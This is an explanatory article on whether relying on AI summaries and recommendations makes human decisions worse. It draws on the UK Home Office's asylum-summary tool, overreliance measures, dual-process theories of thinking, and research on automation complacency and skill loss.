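# Does relying on AI summaries and advice make human decisions worse?

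## What the question is and how it can be tested

People increasingly read AI summaries instead of the original documents, and take AI recommendations instead of working out answers themselves. Most of these AI systems are large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn to write from vast amounts of text. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21% of US workers told the Pew Research Center in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists now study whether relying on AI in this way makes people reason less carefully and make worse decisions. Earlier researchers asked much the same about autopilots, calculators and satellite navigation.

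In the United Kingdom, for example, officials at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide an asylum claim after studying the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 they have also had a tool that uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript. The ministry tested the tool in 2024 in two of its decision-making units. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript than a comparison group without it. Assessors then checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share from each group.

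In the pilot, however, specialists read every summary in advance and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so officials seldom had to catch a bad one. The Home Office relied on officials' own accounts to check whether they depended too heavily on the tool. None of the 11 people it interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but they could have been influenced without noticing. The Home Office also did not test how well officials handled a transcript without a summary after weeks of working with summaries.

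*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended, estimates that specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries in live use between April and July 2026. Of the 203 summaries they did check, 45 (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). That figure and the pilot's 9% measure different things. Under the newer marking scheme, a summary fails if it is factually inconsistent or useless for understanding the outline of a case. Leaving out the most important facts lowers a separate score, which cannot cause a summary to fail.

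There is also a dispute about how the tool saves 23 minutes, and the timings fit both explanations. Illingworth argues that officials save this time by reading less of the transcript, so the tool helps only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Officials in the pilot gave a more innocent explanation. They said the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about, and a reader who knows the outline can get through fifty pages faster without skipping any. The minister Alex Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the rules still require officials to read all the evidence before deciding.

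### Four separate claims

Arguments about cases like this one tend to run together four claims:

1. People make worse decisions with the AI than they would make without it.
2. People think less while they are using it.
3. People perform worse later, when they no longer have it.
4. These effects add up over years.

If an AI summary omits the passage that an asylum claim depends on, an official who studies the summary for an hour may still decide worse than a colleague who skimmed the transcript and happened to see the passage. The decision is then worse even though nobody thought less. If the summary is complete and accurate, the official may glance at it, make a quick judgment instead of reasoning carefully, and decide as well as before. The decision may even be better, because tired readers of long transcripts also miss things.

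Later performance can differ from what a person's effort and decisions while using the tool would suggest. An official may compare summary and transcript line by line, think hard and decide well, and still grow slower at finding the key passages in a raw transcript, because the tool now finds them. Another may put in little effort for a month and lose no skill, because a month is short compared with ten years of practice.

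The claim about years is about how an effect changes over time. A drop in unaided performance might disappear after a week's practice, or performance might level off slightly below where it started. A loss could also be too small to detect after three months but large after ten years, so every short experiment would miss it even though the long-run claim was true. A profession can also lose a skill because newcomers never learn it, even if no existing member loses it.

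### Offloading, reliance and skill

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot. According to Margondai and colleagues, offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for the material handed over, and people often decide what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. Unaided skill does not always decline, however. In two meta-analyses, which pooled the results of 79 and 54 classroom studies, calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A chatbot might differ from a calculator because it can take over composing an argument as well as doing the arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

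Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. Research on older machines uses two related terms. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, and automation bias refers to the errors that follow from a system's wrong advice or its failure to flag a problem. The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting advice that was better than one's own answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

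Researchers usually measure reliance in two steps. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of this kind of decision and found the two-step method in 20 of them. They also found disagreement about what to count. Some researchers score every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Others leave out the cases in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, because an AI that merely agrees with a mistake has not caused it. The stricter count uses only cases that begin with a disagreement between a right answer and a wrong one:

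| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

People can over-rely on an AI and still make better decisions overall. For example, an official might get 70 of 100 cases right alone, while an AI gets 90 right. If the official always follows the AI, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. The official might have got six of the AI's ten errors right alone. Those six cases are overreliance, but following the AI also corrects 26 of the official's own errors. An experimenter who showed people only cases with wrong advice would find the six errors and miss the 26 corrections.

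Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. An official who joined the Home Office last month and has worked from summaries since the first day has no such skill to lose, but may never acquire it. This matters for testing because only veterans have an earlier record to compare with their present one. The remedy may also differ, since veterans can brush up on a skill that newcomers have to be taught from the beginning.

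In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) concede that calculators are worth some loss of speed in mental arithmetic, since they are highly reliable and replace one well-defined ability. They worry about language models because the models still make mistakes across the range of work people give them, and because relying on them could weaken the abilities people need to notice those mistakes, such as critical reasoning and judgment. They also distinguish overreliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a settled pattern of letting the machine do what one could do oneself, and either can occur without the other.

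### Measuring the quality of a decision

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It requires a known right answer, which asylum decisions lack. The Home Office used its internal quality assessments instead, but an assessor can approve a decision that is wrong about what happened to the claimant. For questions such as whether to change careers, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest checking whether people reached their goal, if necessary days or weeks later.

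Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if they get 90 right and overconfident if they get only 60. To measure calibration, researchers collect a confidence rating with every answer, group the answers by rating, and compare each group's average rating with its share of correct answers. A fluent summary could raise a reader's confidence without changing their accuracy, which would give them less reason to look for more information.

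Good decision-makers also sometimes suspend judgment because they don't know enough to answer. To measure this, experimenters have to let people say "I don't know" or ask for more evidence, rather than require a yes or no in every case, and see whether people choose these options when they would otherwise have been wrong.

The evidence a person consults is the closest thing to a visible sign of their thinking. Researchers can log which documents someone opens, whether they click through to a source, and what follow-up questions they ask. Ibrahim and colleagues note that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual scores look good. These logs are an imperfect measure of thinking, since a person can stare at a page without taking it in, or need only one glance because they know the subject.

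Other common measures record how far advice moves people. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which someone changes their answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Neither measure shows whether the person should have followed the advice. Both also work poorly for summaries, because a summary usually contains no single recommendation to accept or reject. It influences readers through what it includes and emphasizes, and they often have no prior opinion against which to measure a change. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about long conversations with a chatbot,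 in which the person and the chatbot shape an answer together over many turns.

Finally, unaided performance is how well a person does the task when the AI is not available. High accuracy with the AI does not show how well the person would do without it.

### Comparisons and statistics

Whether people "do worse with AI" depends on what they are compared with. For decisions made with the AI, the basic comparison is with similar people who decide the same cases without AI. Few people who lack a chatbot go without any help, so a group with a search engine is often more realistic. That group also helps isolate the cause of any drop in thinking. If people who search the web reason just as little as those who use AI, the likely cause is easy access to information in general, and if they reason more, the likely cause is the AI's ready-made answer. A group with a human adviser is useful for a similar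 reason, because some deference to an AI may be ordinary deference to advice, as when ministers read civil servants' summaries or patients follow doctors' recommendations.

The natural way to test whether using AI affects people's later performance without it is to compare that performance with their own before they had the AI. The test also needs a group that never had the AI, because people improve with practice, get tired, and meet harder or easier cases. Newcomers who never learned the skill have no earlier performance to compare, so they can only be compared with newcomers who trained without the AI. Testing for effects over years requires repeatedly testing both users and non-users without the AI over a long period.

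The best way to make any of these comparisons fair is to assign the AI at random. With enough people, the groups will then be similar in talent, motivation and other respects, so any difference in results too large to be luck can be attributed to the AI. The Home Office chose units for its pilot by their availability and does not describe any random assignment, so its groups may have differed from the start.

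When researchers don't assign people to groups, they can measure only correlation, the tendency of two things to rise and fall together, expressed as a number from −1 to +1. A correlation does not show which of the two causes the other, or whether something else causes both. This limit applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones. Margondai and colleagues report that across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Technology may have kept their minds in shape, or people whose minds are failing may give up their devices.

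Researchers use Cohen's d to compare effect sizes across experiments with different tests. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If one group averages 75 points, another averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. Hedges' g is nearly the same number, with a correction for small samples.

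Whether AI appears to help or harm decisions can depend on the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. As Margondai and colleagues report the results, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Only the first comparison bears on whether someone should use the AI or do without it. Results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. Study participants also often differ from the professionals who make high-stakes decisions. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, they were lay people or online crowd workers, who lack an asylum official's training and don't decide anyone's future.

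### How an international panel rates the evidence

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that handing cognitive tasks to AI may harm critical thinking and memory, but they call the research "nascent" and ask for further studies to support the findings.

Bengio and colleagues rely on two results in particular. In the first, clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI about three months after AI support was introduced. The share of colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues give this drop as 6%, but it is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the starting rate. The result is also contested, and Margondai and colleagues point out that only nineteen doctors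 took part and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The second result is a correlation among 666 people, in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. This may be because people who dislike effortful thinking turn to AI most.

Bengio and colleagues find that evidence is most limited on long-term effects. Few researchers have followed the same users over time, and outsiders have little access to records of how people use these systems. Without such data, researchers can't easily tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone thinks.

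## Reflexive and reflective thinking, and theories of what AI does to them

Psychologists who ask whether AI makes people think less usually define "thinking less" using dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into two kinds. Reflexive thinking, often called System 1, is fast, automatic judgment that takes little effort. Reflective thinking, or System 2, is slow, effortful reasoning that can check a first answer and overrule it. The worry is that people who receive a ready-made answer from an AI skip reflective thinking.

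### The bat-and-ball problem

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used a small arithmetic problem to show the difference between reflexive and reflective thinking. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

The answer "10 cents" comes to mind at once. Most people seem to reach it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, according to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd's review of later research. But if the ball cost 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference would be only 90 cents. Someone who notices this conflict can hold back the first answer and work out a better one. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents.

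A person who solves the problem this way thinks of a first answer, notices a conflict and overrides the answer. Noticing the conflict is the hard part. Frederick found that nearly everyone who avoided "10 cents" gave the right answer, so very few people found the algebra too hard. He contrasts the problem with finding the square root of 19,163, where no first answer comes to mind that would need overriding.

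Frederick added two similar problems to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 (five minutes, though 100 comes to mind). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake (day 47, though 24 comes to mind). Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American university students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three, and a third of them got none right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% got all three.

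He also had evidence that the wrong answer comes first. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem on paper had often crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents" next to it, but never the other way round. When he asked respondents what percentage of others would solve it, those who had answered "10 cents" guessed 92%, and those who had answered "5 cents" guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high, but the people who had solved the problem knew that it had a tempting wrong answer.

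### Versions of the theory

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the two systems in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes his conclusion from the problem that many people trust their intuitions too much and avoid mental effort because they find it mildly unpleasant.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a more cautious version. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes rather than systems, because many unrelated mental processes run without effort and no single system in the brain produces them all. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever something triggers it. A Type 2 process uses working memory, the limited store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. Type 2 processes also let people keep a supposition separate from what they believe, as when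 someone supposes that the ball costs 10 cents to see what would follow. They treat other familiar differences between the two types, such as speed, as typical but not essential.

Evans and Stanovich also hold that the two types work in sequence. A Type 1 process supplies a default answer, and Type 2 reasoning may or may not intervene. The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both types run at the same time and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use for every judgment.

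The words "reflexive" and "reflective" are close to those of Matthew Lieberman, a neuroscientist who studies social judgment. According to Shaw and Nave's summary in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Lieberman described an X-system of reflexive, emotion-driven processes and a C-system of reflective, controlled ones in 2007. He later used brain imaging to argue that the two kinds of process really are different. If reflection were just a more intense form of reflexive processing, the same brain regions should become more active, but he found that different regions take over. Evans and Stanovich accept this reasoning, though they think his dividing line between conscious and nonconscious thought is too vague.

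Stanovich also distinguishes the capacity to reason from the disposition to do so. Capacity is roughly what intelligence tests measure, and it includes the ability to hold back one answer while considering another. Disposition includes tendencies such as gathering information before deciding and matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence. Able people who lack the disposition may not use their ability. In one experiment that Evans and Stanovich describe, people of higher ability resisted the influence of their existing beliefs only when the experimenters told them to reason logically.

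The Cognitive Reflection Test measures a mix of ability and disposition, and Frederick, who created it, described what it measures as an "ability or disposition". Toplak, West and Stanovich argue in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that it measures a tendency to save mental effort, which intelligence tests do not measure.

A chatbot might change people's inclination to reflect without changing their capacity for it, or the reverse. If it only makes them less inclined to reflect, they may think less while using it but still reason as well as before when they have to. A loss of capacity would be more serious, because they would do worse even when they tried. A low test score after a month of using a chatbot could come from either, unless the researchers also gave people a strong reason to try.

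### What the critics say

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. They mainly object that the features theorists assign to each system do not reliably occur together. A process can be fast without being unconscious, for instance. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) similarly argue that six either-or features can combine in 64 ways, but only two of those combinations should exist if there are just two systems, each with a fixed set of features. They propose that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and that one theory can explain both.

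Theorists usually assign uncontrollable processes to System 1 and intentional ones to System 2. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts a counterexample from Melnikoff and Bargh (2018). The first answer people think of in the bat-and-ball problem, the field's favourite example of System 1, is both uncontrollable and intentional. It is uncontrollable, since no experimenter has found a way to make people think first of 8 cents or 13 cents, and intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

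Another criticism is that some people are right from the start. On the standard account, people who answer "5 cents" first think of "10 cents" and then correct it. To test this, psychologists have asked people to answer twice, first under time pressure while doing a memory task, and again after time to think. Many of those who ended with "5 cents" had already given that answer the first time. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that theorists should stop assuming that only deliberation can produce certain answers. He adds that existing explanations of how people switch from intuition to deliberation fail because they rely on that assumption.

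Andrew Meyer, who has studied the problem with Frederick, doubts that correct intuitions are so common. In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, he points out that many of the quick correct answers came after people had seen several versions of the problem, so they may have been using a method they had just learned. In Byrd's own research, in which people think aloud, about 20% to 80% of correct answers came without reflection, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

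Meyer and Frederick's results cast doubt on reflection as well, since people can evidently reflect at some length and use the time to defend their first answer. In 2023 they published 59 studies of the problem with more than 70,000 participants. Many people stuck with "10 cents" even after the researchers told them it was wrong. In one experiment, some participants worked out prices for a more expensive bat and ball, and most arrived at $100 and $10. The researchers gave others those two prices, then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices thought so, but three-quarters of those who had worked them out tried to argue that they did. Time pressure greatly reduced the number of correct solutions, while encouraging people to take longer had little effect.

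### What survives the criticism

Evans and Stanovich concede that psychologists have coined too many labels and that the listed features don't always occur together. They also call it a fallacy to blame reflexive thinking for every error and credit reflection with every right answer, since quick judgments are often good where people have learned from practice which cues to trust.

They still defend the distinction between processes that need working memory and processes that do not. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. About 71% accepted an invalid argument for the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form for the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people. When people have to hurry or hold something else in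 memory, they rely more on believability and less on logic. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both influences should weaken.

Kruglanski's *Only One?* (2013) responds to this defence by arguing that the model Evans and Stanovich end up with looks much like the single-process model they reject, and *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that their narrower definitions fail too. A group including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys accused Melnikoff and Bargh of attacking ideas that current theorists had already refuted, and Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on De Neys, accepts the distinction as a rough guide but not as an accurate description of behaviour.

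A rough distinction between reflexive and reflective thinking is enough for most questions about AI. People often have an answer before they have checked it, and checking takes time and working memory, whether the mind has two kinds of process or one that runs with more or less effort. The critics' stronger objection is to the idea that reflection reliably corrects intuition. An AI user who stops reflecting may lose little on a problem where reflection would only have helped them justify a wrong answer.

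### How a ready-made answer could prevent reflection

How right an answer feels affects whether people check it. Evans and Stanovich report that people who are confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, apply this idea to chatbots. They propose that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative and so examine it less. People then feel less of the conflict or doubt that would ordinarily prompt them to reflect, or none at all. They may also receive the chatbot's answer before forming their own, which leaves them nothing to compare it with.

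Suppose someone asks a chatbot the bat-and-ball problem and it replies "10 cents" with a short explanation. If the person had also thought of 10 cents, the agreement looks like confirmation. If the chatbot replies "5 cents", the disagreement may prompt the person to work out the answer. Shaw and Nave say that an unexpected output can lead people to deliberate more. It follows that an AI's mistakes should be most dangerous when people would make the same ones themselves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, all of the chatbot's wrong answers were of this kind, because they instructed it to give the intuitive error. An AI that makes less intuitive mistakes might mislead fewer people.

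The mechanism is still largely an inference. Shaw and Nave mainly recorded whether people consulted the chatbot, whether they followed it, whether they were right and how confident they felt. These measures are consistent with people sensing no conflict, but they do not show directly whether people sensed one. Meyer and Frederick's experiment with the prices gives some reason to expect the opposite, since people checked prices they had received far better than prices they had worked out themselves. However, those participants received the prices as plain facts, not as a solution that someone vouched for, and the researchers then asked the question that exposed the error, which a chatbot's user has to think of unprompted.

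### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave build a larger theory around this mechanism. They argue that dual-process theories assume all thinking happens inside the brain, and they add a System 3, their name for reasoning done by AI outside it. They call their framework Tri-System Theory and describe several routes from a problem to an answer:

| Route | Sequence | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Problem → System 1 → answer | Accepts the first thought |
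| Deliberation | Problem → System 1 → conflict → System 2 → answer | Notices a conflict and reasons it through |
| Offloading | Problem → System 1 or 2 → AI → System 1 or 2 → answer | Uses the AI's output within their own reasoning |
| Surrender | Problem → System 1, briefly → AI → answer | Adopts the AI's answer without checking it |
| Autopilot | Problem → AI → answer | Passes on the AI's answer without any thought |

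Other routes are mixed. A person may check the AI's answer before adopting it, or adopt it first and find reasons for it afterwards. Long use of an AI may also gradually change the person's intuitions.

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this general readiness to defer to AI from automation bias, which they regard as a set of particular errors. They also use "offloading" more narrowly than most researchers do, to mean only deliberate delegation by someone who keeps thinking, such as a person who uses a calculator within a longer piece of reasoning. In the usual, broader sense, surrender is a kind of offloading.

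Autopilot is harder to make sense of. Shaw and Nave write that on this route the problem never enters the brain, but someone who reads an AI's answer and types it into a form has done at least some mental work. The description better fits cases where software acts on the AI's output without the person taking part.

An outside observer would also have difficulty telling the routes apart. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted those who followed it as surrendering and those who rejected it and answered correctly as offloading. By this rule, someone who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning but missed the flaw has surrendered, and someone who ignored the chatbot and solved the problem alone has offloaded. When the chatbot is right, every route can end in the same answer. Shaw and Nave found that people usually followed the wrong answers, but this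 doesn't show how much thinking they did first.

### System 0

In Tri-System Theory, a person usually has a problem first and then turns to the AI. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that AI increasingly affects thinking earlier, because search engines, feeds and assistants select what people see before they have formed a question. They call this layer System 0 because it comes before System 1 (intuition) and System 2 (deliberation), which both then work from that selection. One of their examples is the AI-written overview at the top of Google's search results, which saves people the work of searching and also determines which facts they learn about.

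Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also connect System 0 to the extended mind, an idea the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man who relies on a notebook to remember things, and argued that the notebook could count as part of his mind. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think the same can be true of an AI that someone uses habitually, trusts and has adapted to their habits. They accept that this is a matter of degree and that not all AI qualifies.

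Otto's notebook serves his own purposes, but AI systems also serve those of the companies that design them. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe a result they call "cognitive colonization", in which aims set by outsiders, such as keeping people engaged, come to shape a person's judgments from within, so that the person takes these judgments for their own. They present this as a theoretical idea, propose signs for recognising it, and do not claim that anyone has yet isolated it in an experiment.

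In practice, the System 0 view differs from Tri-System Theory by describing a danger of AI summaries that would remain even if nobody surrendered. Suppose an asylum official reads in a summary that a claimant's account is inconsistent. Simply accepting this would be surrender, and a more careful official would avoid the mistake. But if the summary leaves out the passage that explains the inconsistency, careful thought helps only if it leads the official back to the transcript.

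That danger does not depend on the claim that AI becomes part of the mind. A civil servant who prepares a minister's briefing also decides what the minister will think about, but nobody considers the civil servant part of the minister's mind. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues respond to such comparisons by arguing that newspapers and television openly give everyone the same selection, while AI adapts to each person and its influence is harder to see. An AI summary that is the same for every official is closer to the briefing.

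Each theory also has trouble saying whether AI is inside or outside the mind. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that Shaw and Nave call AI a third system of thought yet say that people surrender to it, when nobody can surrender to a part of themselves. They admit that their own view must also explain how something can colonise a mind it belongs to. They answer that an AI can become part of a person's thinking without being native to it, as a naturalised citizen is fully a citizen without having been born one. These disputes are about where to draw the boundary of a mind, and settling them wouldn't change whether an official overlooks a missing passage.

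### Is surrender just deference?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raise a more testable objection to Shaw and Nave. Patients accept a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and people with little time similarly accept a colleague's recommendation. Philosophers call this epistemic deference, and it long predates computers. If cognitive surrender is the same thing, explaining it doesn't require a new system of thought. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, but trust probably predicts deference to any authority. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce the same results. If AI advice differs only in being faster and always available, they regard that as a difference of degree.

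Shaw and Nave anticipated part of this objection. In one experiment they paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. They reasoned that if people deferred because they believed the AI was accurate, learning of its errors should make them defer less. The payments and feedback did make people follow wrong answers less often, but did not stop them entirely. Ordinary deference would also produce this result. Each participant worked on only seven problems, one of them without the chatbot, and the chatbot was wrong on about half of the other six, so participants had only about three errors from which to learn that it was unreliable. The payments may also have made people try harder, whatever they believed about the AI.

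The objection also fits poorly with evidence that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite for System 0. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people's biases grew more when they interacted with a biased AI than when they interacted with other people. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than deference is involved. If so, a human adviser might not reproduce Shaw and Nave's results. But the effect may be larger simply because a machine repeats the same bias more consistently than people do, which would make the bias easier to absorb.

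They also cite Vicente and Matute (2023), whose participants made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and kept making its errors after it was removed. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that Tri-System Theory cannot easily explain this, because surrender ends when the person stops consulting the AI. But Shaw and Nave's mixed routes include lasting changes to intuition, which would explain the result. Ordinary teaching would explain it too, since students also keep a bad teacher's mistakes after the course ends.

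### When it makes sense to defer

Even if surrender is a form of deference, it may be a poor form. Shaw and Nave say that it is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where the AI is statistically more reliable than the person. Whether to check a piece of advice depends on what the check costs and how many errors it would prevent. As a simple model:

net gain from checking = [q × d − (1 − q) × f] × L − c

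Here q is the share of advice that is wrong, d is the chance that a check corrects wrong advice, f is the chance that a check makes someone reject good advice, L is the loss from a wrong decision and c is the effort of checking. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and checking corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 1% of its right answers. Checking then prevents three errors per 100 cases and adds about one. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing ten hours of work, a check is worth making as long as it takes less than about 12 minutes.

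A patient with no medical training has a low d and perhaps a high f, so deferring to the doctor is usually sensible. The case for checking is much stronger for an asylum official, who is trained to judge the evidence, can open the transcript, and can do the claimant enormous harm by wrongly refusing the claim. But the official has to do the checking, while the claimant suffers the harm, so officials who are short of time may check too little even if each is acting reasonably from their own point of view.

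The calculation also requires some idea of how often the adviser is wrong. A patient can judge a doctor by licence and training, but a chatbot's user may have little to judge by except the wording of the answer, and a chatbot can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Evans and Stanovich warn that quick judgments fail in what they call hostile environments, where familiar cues are missing or other people arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers do. If companies train chatbots to sound convincing, a confident tone becomes one of these arranged cues. It is reasonable to defer to a chatbot because of its record on similar questions but not because of its tone, though an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

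### An experiment to separate the theories

The most direct test, suggested by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, is to give people the same advice from a human. Researchers would randomly assign participants to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser, and both advisers would give the same answers in the same words, including the same mistakes. If people followed the human's wrong answers just as often and felt just as confident, ordinary deference would explain Shaw and Nave's results, and System 3 would add little to the explanation. The practical problem would remain, because AI is available all day and few people have a confident human adviser who is.

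If people followed the AI more often, it might be only because they believe computers are better at arithmetic, which would make the extra deference reasonable. To rule this out, the researchers could tell both groups how often their adviser had been right in the past and ask participants how reliable they expected it to be. They would also need to measure thinking as well as agreement, for example by checking whether people tried the sum themselves or could explain the answer afterwards. Using a live human adviser would introduce other differences, since people may hesitate to bother a person or feel embarrassed to ask. The researchers could separate these from beliefs about the source by showing every group the same written advice and changing only the adviser's name.

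System 0 concerns what people see before they ask for advice, so comparing advisers in this way would not test it. Researchers could test it by giving participants either a full case file or an extract that omits one decisive fact. Some participants would believe that an AI had made the extract, and others that a person had. If even those who reasoned carefully made worse decisions with the extract, the selection itself would be causing the harm. If they went back to the full file less often when they believed an AI had made the extract, AI would be adding to the ordinary risk of reading a summary. The stronger claim, that AI becomes part of how a person thinks, would take longer to test. Participants would have to use a personalised system for weeks and then work without it, and researchers would compare them with people who had spent the same weeks with a human assistant.

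## Automation complacency and skill loss before chatbots

Long before chatbots, computers did much of the work of running chemical plants, power stations and airliners, while human operators watched them and took over if something went wrong. Psychologists who study these operators have tested two fears people now have about AI: that people check a machine too little when it does the work for them, and that they do the work worse when they have to do it themselves.

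### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. A designer who considers human operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, but the operators still have to do whatever the designer could not automate. Usually this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

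Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gives the example of changing the output of an industrial process. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Operators who have only watched the process for a long time may have become beginners again. They also take over only when something has gone wrong and controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

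Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In plants run by hand, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time for this. An asylum official who opens the transcript only when a summary looks odd has a milder version of this problem, because they have to judge one passage without knowing the rest of the interview.

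Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble telling when its decisions are wrong.

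Checking everything does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

She also saw that the harm might fall mainly on newcomers. The operators monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had learned the work by hand, and she reported concern that the plants were relying on skills the next generation would never acquire. She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

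Bainbridge based her paper's argument on earlier studies and examples from industry. She ran no experiment of her own, but other researchers later tested several parts of the argument.

### Steady automation and complacency

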